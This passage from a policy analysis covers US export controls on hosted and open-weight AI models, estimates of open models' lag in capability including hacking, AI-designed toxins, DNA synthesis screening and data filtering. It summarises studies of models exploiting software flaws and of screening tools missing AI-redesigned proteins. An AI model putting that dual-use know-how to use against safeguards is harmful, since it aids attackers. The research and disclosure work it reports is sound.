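The order also depended on a contested reading of the word "export". Someone who uses a hosted model gets answers from it but never receives the weights. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law. But he notes that a control on weights alone would affect only foreign employees with access to them, not ordinary users. Some of those employees might be needed to fix the safeguards.

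The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export as long as the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. The Mondaq analysis cites three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the department's website after the order. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, a step that would hardly have been necessary if officials already had that power.

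The law on deemed exports raises the same difficulty, because it requires a "release" of technology or source code. The department said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release. The rule also does not cover object code, the form of a program that runs on a machine. The essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog concludes that it is a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model behind it.

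The government could reply that access lets a laboratory slowly acquire a model's abilities through distillation, by sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat the release of object code as a deemed export. The comparison may understate the government's point, since Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models this way. But distillation would better justify a limit on mass querying than a ban on individual foreign users.

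Officials could instead have said that particular answers were controlled technology. This would have avoided the question of release, because a user plainly receives the answer. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers answers that are necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyber-attacks. But Lutnick named the models in his letter and did not identify which controlled items their answers might help someone make.

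Another problem is that Lutnick's order required a licence for every foreigner in the world, while the military-intelligence rule applies only to named countries, including China and Russia. The members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control.

Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under its emergency powers, which suggests that a government can regulate remote access with the right statute. But Congress has barred controls on "informational materials" under those powers, and a model that answers in text may fall under that term.

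One customer raised some of these points in a lawsuit. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, lost access to Fable 5 and sued on 23 June, asking a judge to vacate the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. It withdrew the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records. The suit ended without a ruling on whether access is an export, so officials can make that claim again.

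The threat of another letter may already affect companies that have not received one. An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models and set up voluntary cooperation instead. Yet on 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Spencer Fane argues that the possibility of criminal penalties makes a voluntary system coercive. Coercion is hard to prove for any one company, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product on a Friday evening has a strong reason to agree to officials' requests.

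Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair statutory process based on technical facts. The Mondaq analysis suggests that, under existing law, BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the export list, to publish technical parameters for the models that concern it. This would restore something like a true list entry, provided that officials can say which parameters make a model dangerous.

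### Leaving open-weight models out

The executive order of 2 June also gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the most capable models. Under the order, the government might get up to 30 days of access before release. In August 2026 the administration decided to leave open-weight models out of federal review.

Industry had campaigned on behalf of open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* traces the campaign to some officials' suggestions that they were about to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. It agrees with the campaigners that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models, like closed ones, pose foreseeable risks in ordinary use, so their developers should also have to reduce those risks to acceptable levels.

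The timing of a review matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. A check before release is therefore officials' last chance to ask the developer of an open-weight model to change anything. The exemption removes that check for open-weight models, where it is most needed.

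The best defence of the exemption is that an American review has little influence over foreign developers. In the same week as the order against Anthropic, Chinese companies released Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, which Transformer describes as comparable models. If the US government had held back American open models for testing, users could have downloaded Chinese ones instead. This is a good argument against making American developers wait for a licence, but a weaker one against testing, because government researchers can download any open model, foreign or American, and learn what defenders need to prepare for.

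A full ban would be much harder to carry out than a review. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement such a ban and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Under present export law, officials would first have to narrow the exclusion for published material, then persuade websites and users to give up files that are legal elsewhere.

### Free speech and a licence for weights

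A rule that requires permission to publish weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. People disagree about whether publishing weights is more like publishing a book or distributing a machine.

Contributors to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, have argued that distributing model weights is not generally protected speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies that view to safety legislation. It argues that a law limiting the transfer of weights because they enable dangerous abilities targets what the weights do, and that the weights themselves generally express nothing. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive. The article also argues that a model's output is generally not protected human expression, but accepts that overly burdensome rules on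 tools for expression would be a concern.

An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because developers build them from human expression and train them to model expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government has to show a compelling need and use the narrowest adequate restriction. The essay doesn't rule out regulating AI, but it calls for lawmakers to be precise about which part of an AI system they are regulating.

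Earlier code cases seem to favour the government, at least for a rule about weights alone. People can't read a file of weights as cryptographers could read Bernstein's source code, so it is more like object code. Krause's ruling on gun files leaves purely functional code unprotected. A developer might reply that researchers share weights so that others can study them and check their results. That reply would be stronger for a university laboratory than for a company selling a product, but it might fail even for the laboratory.

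A licensing system could still face a constitutional challenge if it also covered research papers about models, because those papers are clearly speech. An order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. When the law requires a licence to speak, courts expect clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge and a government justification for any refusal.

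Vagle argued in October 2026 that lawmakers should build such protections into any system for licensing weights, however the courts answer the speech question. The June order suggests why this would be sensible. Clear standards would have answered much of what the members of Congress asked about it, and a right to prompt review would have let Anthropic contest the evidence about the jailbreak. But officials who must first satisfy published criteria may be unable to stop a dangerous release over a weekend. A law could therefore allow emergency orders that expire after a few days unless a judge extends them. This would help with a hosted model, but if a developer has already published the weights, people may have downloaded thousands of copies before the hearing.

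## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it could gain at most the time until somebody else offered the same abilities. Researchers have measured one important delay of this kind, the time it takes open-weight models to roughly match the scores of the best closed models. Their estimates for 2026 range from about three to eight months.

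### Routes of spread, and what a list could do about each

An ability can get from one developer to everyone else in at least five ways:

- People copy weights that a developer has published. A list can help only before publication, while the developer still holds the file.
- Thieves take weights that a developer meant to keep. A list entry could oblige the developer to guard the file and make it a crime to hold a stolen copy, but it can't retrieve the copy.
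- A rival distils the model, training its own on the answers. No weights change hands, so officials would have to restrict who may use the model, or how heavily.
- Engineers read about a method and apply it. In the United States, the published exclusion and the First Amendment leave a list little scope here.
- Another team works out the method for itself. A list could slow that team only by covering something it has to buy, such as chips.

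The lag estimates don't separate the last three routes, because evaluators test a finished model without seeing how its developer made it. This makes the estimates less useful for deciding what to control. Limits on access to closed models would lengthen the lag if open-weight developers catch up mainly through distillation, but would achieve little if they catch up mainly through their own research. The estimates hardly cover theft, since someone who steals a model has no reason to submit it for testing.

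### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. They used a generous rule that counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of their simulated re-runs of the scores. When they required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

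Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, illustrates the stricter rule. It scores 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November (153.5). On those figures, it was five months behind at release and more than six months behind by the end of May, and the gap grows until someone releases a better open model.

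In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran it ten times on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

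CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, treats models like students taking an exam. It assumes that a model *i* with ability *θ*ᵢ solves a task *j* of difficulty *δ*ⱼ with probability

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)),

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. By this method DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, performs about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI gives it a score of 800, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier. Since 400 points mean tenfold higher odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task where GPT-5.5 has an even chance, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a 7% chance, so a lag of a few months can hide a large difference in ability.

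CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the newer Chinese model similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Other estimates fall in much the same range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies an Epoch AI index of hacking skills to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. In December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

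| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the evaluator tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
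| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6–7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Frontier scores | About 3 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI also found it almost level with Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA, a public set of hard science questions, at 90% against 91%. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and never published, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or the questions can end up in its training data. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate of eight months is probably more accurate for this model than DeepSeek's two. Epoch AI relies heavily on public benchmarks and acknowledges that its estimate of four months may be too low for this reason.

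Evaluators usually measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had the model for some time before then. A company may also keep its best model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos before June 2026. The lag would be longer if measured from the day a capability first existed anywhere.

It isn't clear that the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since fallen to four to seven. Epoch AI's average across all abilities rose from three months to four over a similar period. According to Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025, but their lead has since grown to 3.3 points. Mozilla campaigns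 for open models, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate that increase.

### Similar scores and different dangers

A model can match the leaders on one hacking test and trail badly on another. On a benchmark for finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. An official who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that there was no lead in hacking capability left to protect.

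The gap with the leading closed models can be widest at the most dangerous step. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers a Moonshot model from July 2026 that beat GLM-5.2 on the same tests. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack on The Last Ones, a simulated network, once in ten tries, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended network by itself if someone gave it a way in. Real networks often have defenders and alarms, which the simulation lacks.

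A model behind the frontier can still be useful to an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. So a model about half a year behind the leaders could already exploit the time between a fix's publication and its installation. Software's good record of defence depends on users installing fixes before attackers can do this.

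Safeguards shorten the lag further for attackers. CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters off, but ordinary customers get them with the filters on. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved developing an attack, and anyone who runs it privately can remove any refusals it has. Someone without special access to a closed model may therefore already get more help from the weaker open model.

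The same lag may not apply to biology or chemistry. AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking tests to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it was compared with. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right, so a confident wrong answer would count as compliance.

### Distillation as an explanation

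American companies have accused Chinese developers of catching up by distillation, and the accusation has become part of the argument over export controls. There is little public evidence for any particular model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2 on security work, suggested it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. OpenAI and Anthropic would be better placed to settle the matter, because they have records of who queried their models and how much.

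The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at building attacks. This would make sense if the closed model's filters blocked most requests for attack code, leaving Moonshot few such answers to train on. In that case, safeguards on a hosted model would protect against imitation as well as misuse. But Kimi K3's results would look the same if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking, so they are weak evidence of distillation.

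### What it takes to run a copy

Someone who has the weights of a large model may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and Tom's Hardware puts the file at about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's recommended set-up for serving it uses 64 or more specialised chips, though the makers of one popular program for running models say eight of the newest chips are enough. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Most lag estimates describe what an open model can do on a large machine, so they understate the lag for someone with a desktop computer.

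Someone without the hardware to run a leading open model can wait for a smaller model to match it or rent cloud servers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Renting is quicker. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from the website Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers, without using Z.ai's own service. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with the older closed models they resembled. Hardware is therefore a serious obstacle to running a leading open model on one's own machines, but a small one to using it for a few days on rented machines, unless the rental company objects.

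Many people use open-weight models. By late 2025, they handled nearly a third of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. In June 2026, its five most used models by volume were all open-weight. These figures leave out private copies, which matter more for control and are much harder to count.

### How a threshold based on computing ages

A fixed threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in the short-lived American entry ECCN 4E091, loses coverage as developers learn to do the same with less computing. If they need *g* times less computing each year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes

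*C*(*t*) = 10^26 / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. With a threefold improvement each year, the requirement after two years is about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. With a sixfold improvement, it is about 2.8 × 10^24. Two years after the 30,000-chip training run in the earlier illustration, another developer could get the same ability in the same time with about 3,300 chips at the slower rate, or about 830 at the faster one. Neither would need a licence.

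These rates are assumptions, and the true rate is hard to establish, but Epoch AI's table of models allows a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24. The number of operations needed therefore fell about sixfold in 21 months, or nearly threefold a year. This is a low estimate because DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher than GPT-4.

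Comparing another pair of models gives a very different result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train, while the version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May reached almost the same score with 4.0 × 10^24. Training methods can't have become eight times as efficient in three months. More likely, the two companies started from different levels of efficiency, or DeepSeek trained its model on other models' answers, and the estimate leaves out the computing used to produce them.

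Training compute is only a loose guide to ability, even among models released around the same time. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, OpenAI's GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 operations and would have fallen below the threshold. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 5 × 10^26 and would have been well above it, but GPT-5 scores slightly higher. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores about the same as Grok 4 and used about 86 times less compute.

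Officials could lower the threshold every year so that it still covers models with a particular ability. At the sixfold annual rate, they would have to cut it to a thirty-sixth of its original value within two years, and each cut would subject more developers to it. A threshold is better suited to choosing which new models to test than to identifying which ones are dangerous.

### The lag and the speed of lawmaking

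Existing control lists change much more slowly than open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The Novichok agents were added to the chemical schedules about two years after the Salisbury attack, and the United States took six years to add the anthrax-like strain of *Bacillus cereus* to its list. With a lag of four to eight months, open-weight developers could catch up with closed models three to six times in two years. An entry that took as long as the Novichok amendment would usually describe a capability already available in models that anyone could download.

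Governments can act faster when they skip consultation. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days after the release of Fable 5, a much shorter time than any estimate of the lag. Acting this quickly secures the remaining months of a lead but does not extend it. AISI describes those months as time for defenders to prepare. That time helps more with software flaws than with diseases that need a new vaccine.

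The government that lists a capability may also have no authority over the company that next decides whether to release it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai chose this delay itself, and an American list entry could not have lengthened it, though a Chinese one might have.

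## Experiments in which AI designs fall outside the lists

A control list can fail even if nobody leaks or copies anything, because software may design a hazard that the list doesn't name. Researchers have tested this possibility with toxic chemicals and proteins. In both fields the software quickly produced many candidates, but the laboratory evidence that such designs work comes only from harmless proteins.

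### Forty thousand candidate poisons

Much of the concern about chemicals goes back to one exercise that Urbina and colleagues published in 2022. An arms control conference in Switzerland had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to talk about how people might misuse such software. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that they had never considered this before. For the exercise, the researchers made a program that normally avoids toxic molecules look for them instead.

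Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that in less than six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as toxic. They included a known nerve agent and new molecules that scored as even more toxic. Nobody made any of them. In a passage that the investment firm Lux Capital quotes, the researchers say they did not assess whether the molecules could be made.

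The exercise showed that a drug company could turn its ordinary software to this purpose in an afternoon. It did not establish how many of the 40,000 molecules would work as weapons. Toxicity scores are predictions based on chemicals already tested, so they are least reliable for the molecules that differ most from those chemicals. A high score also doesn't mean that a molecule is unlisted, since the family entries in the chemical schedules may already cover some close relatives of known agents.

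Suppose that one in a thousand of the 40,000 candidates, an invented figure, was both as toxic as predicted and practical to make. That would be 40 chemicals, more than twice the number of entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first schedule. But an attacker wouldn't know which 40, and would have to make and test a great many candidates to find out. Officials who wanted to list the 40 would have the same problem. They could list all 40,000, but nearly all the entries would be useless, and the list would make the few dangerous ones public.

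The researchers' recommendations, as King's College London summarises them, include offering models through an interface that the owner controls, a hotline for reporting anyone who designs toxic molecules for non-medical ends, and ethics training for students. The researchers did not ask for a longer list. They pointed out that many companies make chemicals to order, with few if any checks on new and extremely toxic ones.

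### What critics answered

Some chemists and biologists thought the exercise had been oversold. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agrees that the reversal was easy, but says nearly everyone in the field already knew it was possible. He argues that a weapon designer needs a chemical that is not only toxic but also practical to produce in quantity and stable enough to use, and the software scored neither of these last two properties. He adds that attackers don't need anything deadlier than existing agents, and that existing antidotes would work just as well against new nerve agents.

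The point about need is persuasive if the attacker only wants to kill people. It is weaker if the attacker also wants to avoid controls, as the designers of the Novichok agents did. Von Csefalvay accepts that an attacker would be interested in a chemical that needs no listed ingredient or that standard instruments miss. In 2022 he could reply that the models of the time didn't help with that. By March 2026 the OPCW experts were less confident because of possible routes that avoid scheduled precursors, though they relied on other people's research.

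Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* compares designing poisons with designing drugs. Drug designers also have to deal with stability, raw materials, manufacturing and regulators, which partly explains why AI hasn't produced miracle cures. The article argues that AI probably won't produce apocalyptic poisons soon for the same reasons. This seems broadly right, but the comparison slightly overstates how hard it is to make a poison, because a drug must also be safe for the patient.

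Von Csefalvay also worries that alarm about such papers will lead to regulation that burdens the many harmless users and does nothing to stop a state. This is a fair objection to restricting the software, but a weaker one to controls on companies that make chemicals to order, because even a well-funded designer has to get the substance made somewhere.

The main change since 2022 is that software can do more of the work before anybody handles a chemical. The OPCW experts describe AI systems that coordinate several stages of design and evaluation by themselves and pursue a broad objective over long periods. They also warn that people can use public prediction tools to screen large numbers of molecules without any traceable laboratory work. Inspectors who look for purchases and stockpiles would find nothing at that stage. These sources contain no evidence that a molecule from Urbina's exercise,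 or one like it, would make a usable weapon.

### How companies screen DNA orders

Biologists can order a gene by sending its DNA sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, describes the two checks that a careful company carries out. It compares the sequence with those of pathogens and toxins on official control lists. If the comparison flags the sequence, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it.

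The first check depends on shared ancestry. Related organisms inherit similar genes, and similar genes usually have similar functions, so a close match to a gene from a listed pathogen is a reasonable warning. The software can therefore flag a gene without any information about its function.

AI design tools weaken that inference. A gene encodes a protein, whose function depends largely on the shape it folds into. Evolution has produced only some of the sequences that would do a given job, and a design tool can generate others with no close natural relative. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) gives the harmless example of esmGFP, a fluorescent protein designed with AI that glowed in laboratory tests even though its sequence differs significantly from those of natural proteins.

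Later work has gone beyond single proteins. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite an experiment in which AI helped to design working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. These results are much firmer than Urbina's because people built and tested the designs. They make it hard to assume that everything harmful will resemble something on a list, though they don't show that a design tool would do equally well with a dangerous protein.

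### The 2025 repair

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a team led from Microsoft (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. The team then worked with the software's makers on updates, which those companies deployed.

According to GlobalSpec, an engineering trade site, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. "Most dangerous" here means the designs that computer predictions rated most likely to keep working. It is unclear how the proteins would behave in reality, so some of the sequences caught, and some of those missed, may not work. The rate also applies to redesigned versions of proteins already known to be a concern. In a comment collected by the Science Media Centre, an expert describes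 the harder task of predicting which newly invented proteins will be dangerous.

Zakaria and colleagues report that the updated tools still varied in performance in later stress tests. Integrated DNA Technologies, a DNA supplier that took part in the study, concludes that companies need to keep testing their tools against new designs.

Still, this is one of the more encouraging results on the subject. Researchers found the weakness before an attack, whereas states amended the chemical schedules only after one. A few software makers could repair it for many suppliers without waiting for a treaty conference. The repair changed how software compared an order with the list of dangerous organisms and didn't require changing the list itself.

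The repair does nothing at a company that doesn't screen. In an audit that Zakaria and colleagues cite, nearly all the suppliers approached shipped hazardous genetic material to a fictitious customer. For now, ordinary failures like this are probably a bigger problem than AI designs that fall outside the lists.

### Who should see the details

The research created an information hazard, since a full account of what the software missed would help someone defeat it. The Tech (2025) reports that the Microsoft researchers took an early paper to a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, told them they probably shouldn't distribute it. The paper in *Science* appeared two years later, after the companies had deployed their updates.

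Security researchers often handle software flaws this way, telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. The approach suits DNA screening because the fix is a software update. It suited the bird flu papers of 2011 less well, because a software update could not make people immune to the altered virus.

A repair leaves some hazard, because suppliers update at different speeds and some designs still get through. But other researchers need the data to check the result and build better tools. Tiered release can meet that need while limiting the hazard. A third party holds the sensitive data, checks each applicant, and gives out only what the applicant's work requires. The published paper can then describe the finding in general terms.

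The American biosecurity board had wanted something similar for the bird flu methods but gave up, partly because no agency would run it. A standing body removes that obstacle, but the data could still leak. If each of 20 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the data in a year, the first leak would come after about five years on average.

Five years may be plenty for screening data, because each update makes the old data less useful to an attacker. A fair test of tiered release is therefore whether the data stayed private until most suppliers had updated, and whether honest researchers, including those in poorer countries, got them without long delays. A scheme that passed this test for screening data could still fail for a pathogen, because the recipe for a pathogen doesn't go out of date in the same way.

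### From lists of organisms to predictions of function

If ancestry is becoming a poorer guide, screeners could look at function directly. Millett and colleagues describe a series of stages, each relying less on the name of an organism than the one before.

The first stage is a better database of sequences of concern. Curators would begin with genes for listed toxins and genes known to help regulated pathogens cause disease. They would record what each sequence does, how strong the evidence is and why it is a concern. Millett and colleagues point to an existing database of antibiotic resistance genes as a model, because it has set rules for inclusion and requires experimental proof of a gene's function. A supplier could then ignore a listed organism's harmless genes and focus on dangerous genes wherever they appeared.

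A database of known sequences is still a list, though a better one, and deciding which genes to flag is difficult. Nearly 70% of the virulence factors in disease-causing bacteria, meaning the features that help them cause disease, also occur in harmless organisms, so flagging the genes for them would often raise a false alarm. Some harmful traits also come from many genes acting together, so no single sequence is responsible.

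The second stage would screen sequences even if nobody had seen them before. Software would estimate what a protein does from its sequence, its predicted shape or the molecules it is likely to bind to, and staff would review an order if the predicted function was dangerous. In 2010, the US National Academy of Sciences thought that predicting risk from genetic data would not become possible soon enough to be useful. By 2023, Millett and colleagues believed this had changed. One model had by then predicted the shapes of more than 600 million proteins, but knowing a protein's shape is not enough to know whether it would harm people.

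Millett and colleagues give no error rates for function prediction, and Berman describes the methods as still under development in 2026. The 97% figure can't be used as a substitute for those error rates, because it measures how well software recognises altered versions of known proteins.

False alarms matter as much as misses. Berman notes that a stricter setting, which flags shorter matches, may catch more risks but also produces more false positives. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and its software catches 97% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have about 1,010 orders to review, and about 1,000 of them would be harmless. Now suppose that a stricter setting halves the misses and doubles the false alarms. Staff would have to review another 1,000 harmless orders a year to catch

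10 × (0.985 − 0.97) = 0.15

more dangerous ones, or about one extra every seven years. That might be worth it if the order could start a pandemic. For a lesser toxin it probably wouldn't be, and a small company might respond by screening less carefully, or not at all.

Both stages also carry the attention hazard that Bostrom described. A public database of sequences of concern would show readers which genes experts fear most. Millett and colleagues warn that a tool for predicting harm might help someone find new harms or ways around existing controls. Suppliers can reduce this risk by keeping the tool on machines they control and limiting who can query it. Esvelt's encrypted comparison would similarly protect the database. But secrecy makes the tool and the database harder for outsiders to check, and scientists may never learn why a company refused their order.

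For these reasons, it makes sense to keep organism lists for more than border checks and prosecutions. Berman describes proposals to add function checks to the existing comparison with listed organisms. The comparison would catch familiar cases with little effort, and customers could dispute the reason for each flag. The less certain predictions of function would be used only for orders that match nothing on the list.

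Even sophisticated prediction could fail, so the scientists Baker and Church, cited by Berman, also propose storing all synthetic gene sequences in repositories that investigators could open only in an emergency. The repositories wouldn't stop a dangerous order, but they might help people trace one afterwards.

### Screening rules and proposals to change them

Most countries don't require any of this. By the count that Zakaria and colleagues cite, only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The true number may be higher, since a company can screen without advertising it, and the share of suppliers isn't the share of orders. But the main rules are still mostly voluntary or unfinished:

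| Place | Instrument | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Conditions on federal funding, and an executive order of May 2025 | The order tells agencies to plan for screening beyond federally funded research |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Would require suppliers to screen and to report suspicious transactions |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, 2024 | Sets out checks on sequences and customers, but compliance is voluntary |
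| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Would have officials approve and oversee suppliers, with offences for breaking the rules |
| International | Standard ISO 20688-2, 2024 | Specifies how to screen, without obliging any country to adopt it |

Members of the US Congress have also begun to consider a law that would require screening of both sequences and customers. The British guidance and the European and New Zealand proposals extend to benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA without going through a supplier that could refuse.

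Voluntary rules put careful companies at a disadvantage, because a supplier that doesn't screen can be cheaper and faster, and may attract customers whom others would question. Berman therefore wants a binding international agreement backed by common technical standards. Since governments may not agree on one, she suggests that the United States, the European Union, China and other large markets could make screening a condition of selling there. She also argues that existing treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, already oblige states to prevent misuse of synthetic DNA, and that states could confirm this reading without renegotiating the treaties.

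Zakaria and colleagues are more worried about asking suppliers for too much at once. If regulators require function prediction from the start, small suppliers in poorer countries may give up on screening altogether. The researchers would start with a basic comparison against recognised datasets, a check of the customer's email, affiliation and delivery address, and a record of each order, and add more advanced methods later. Some of them work for organisations that develop screening tools, so they have some interest in wider adoption. Their order of priorities still seems right, because a company that checks nothing would gain far more from an ordinary list than a company with good software would from slightly better prediction.

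## Experiments in keeping hazardous knowledge out of AI models

AI developers can leave hazardous material out of a model's training data. This lets them act earlier than DNA suppliers, who can refuse an order only after someone has designed what to order. Filtering doesn't withdraw anything already published, but a model that wasn't trained on the dangerous papers should be less able to explain them. In experiments so far, filtering has weakened models' knowledge of the chosen subject with little measurable harm to their other knowledge.

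Most other safeguards leave the knowledge in place. A developer can train a finished model to refuse certain questions, or try to make it "unlearn" a subject, but both have proved easy to undo. Filtering happens before or during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

### From a topic to a filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public account of the process in *Deep Ignorance*. To define what counted as hazardous, they first made what was in effect a control list of words. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents that other researchers had collected as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

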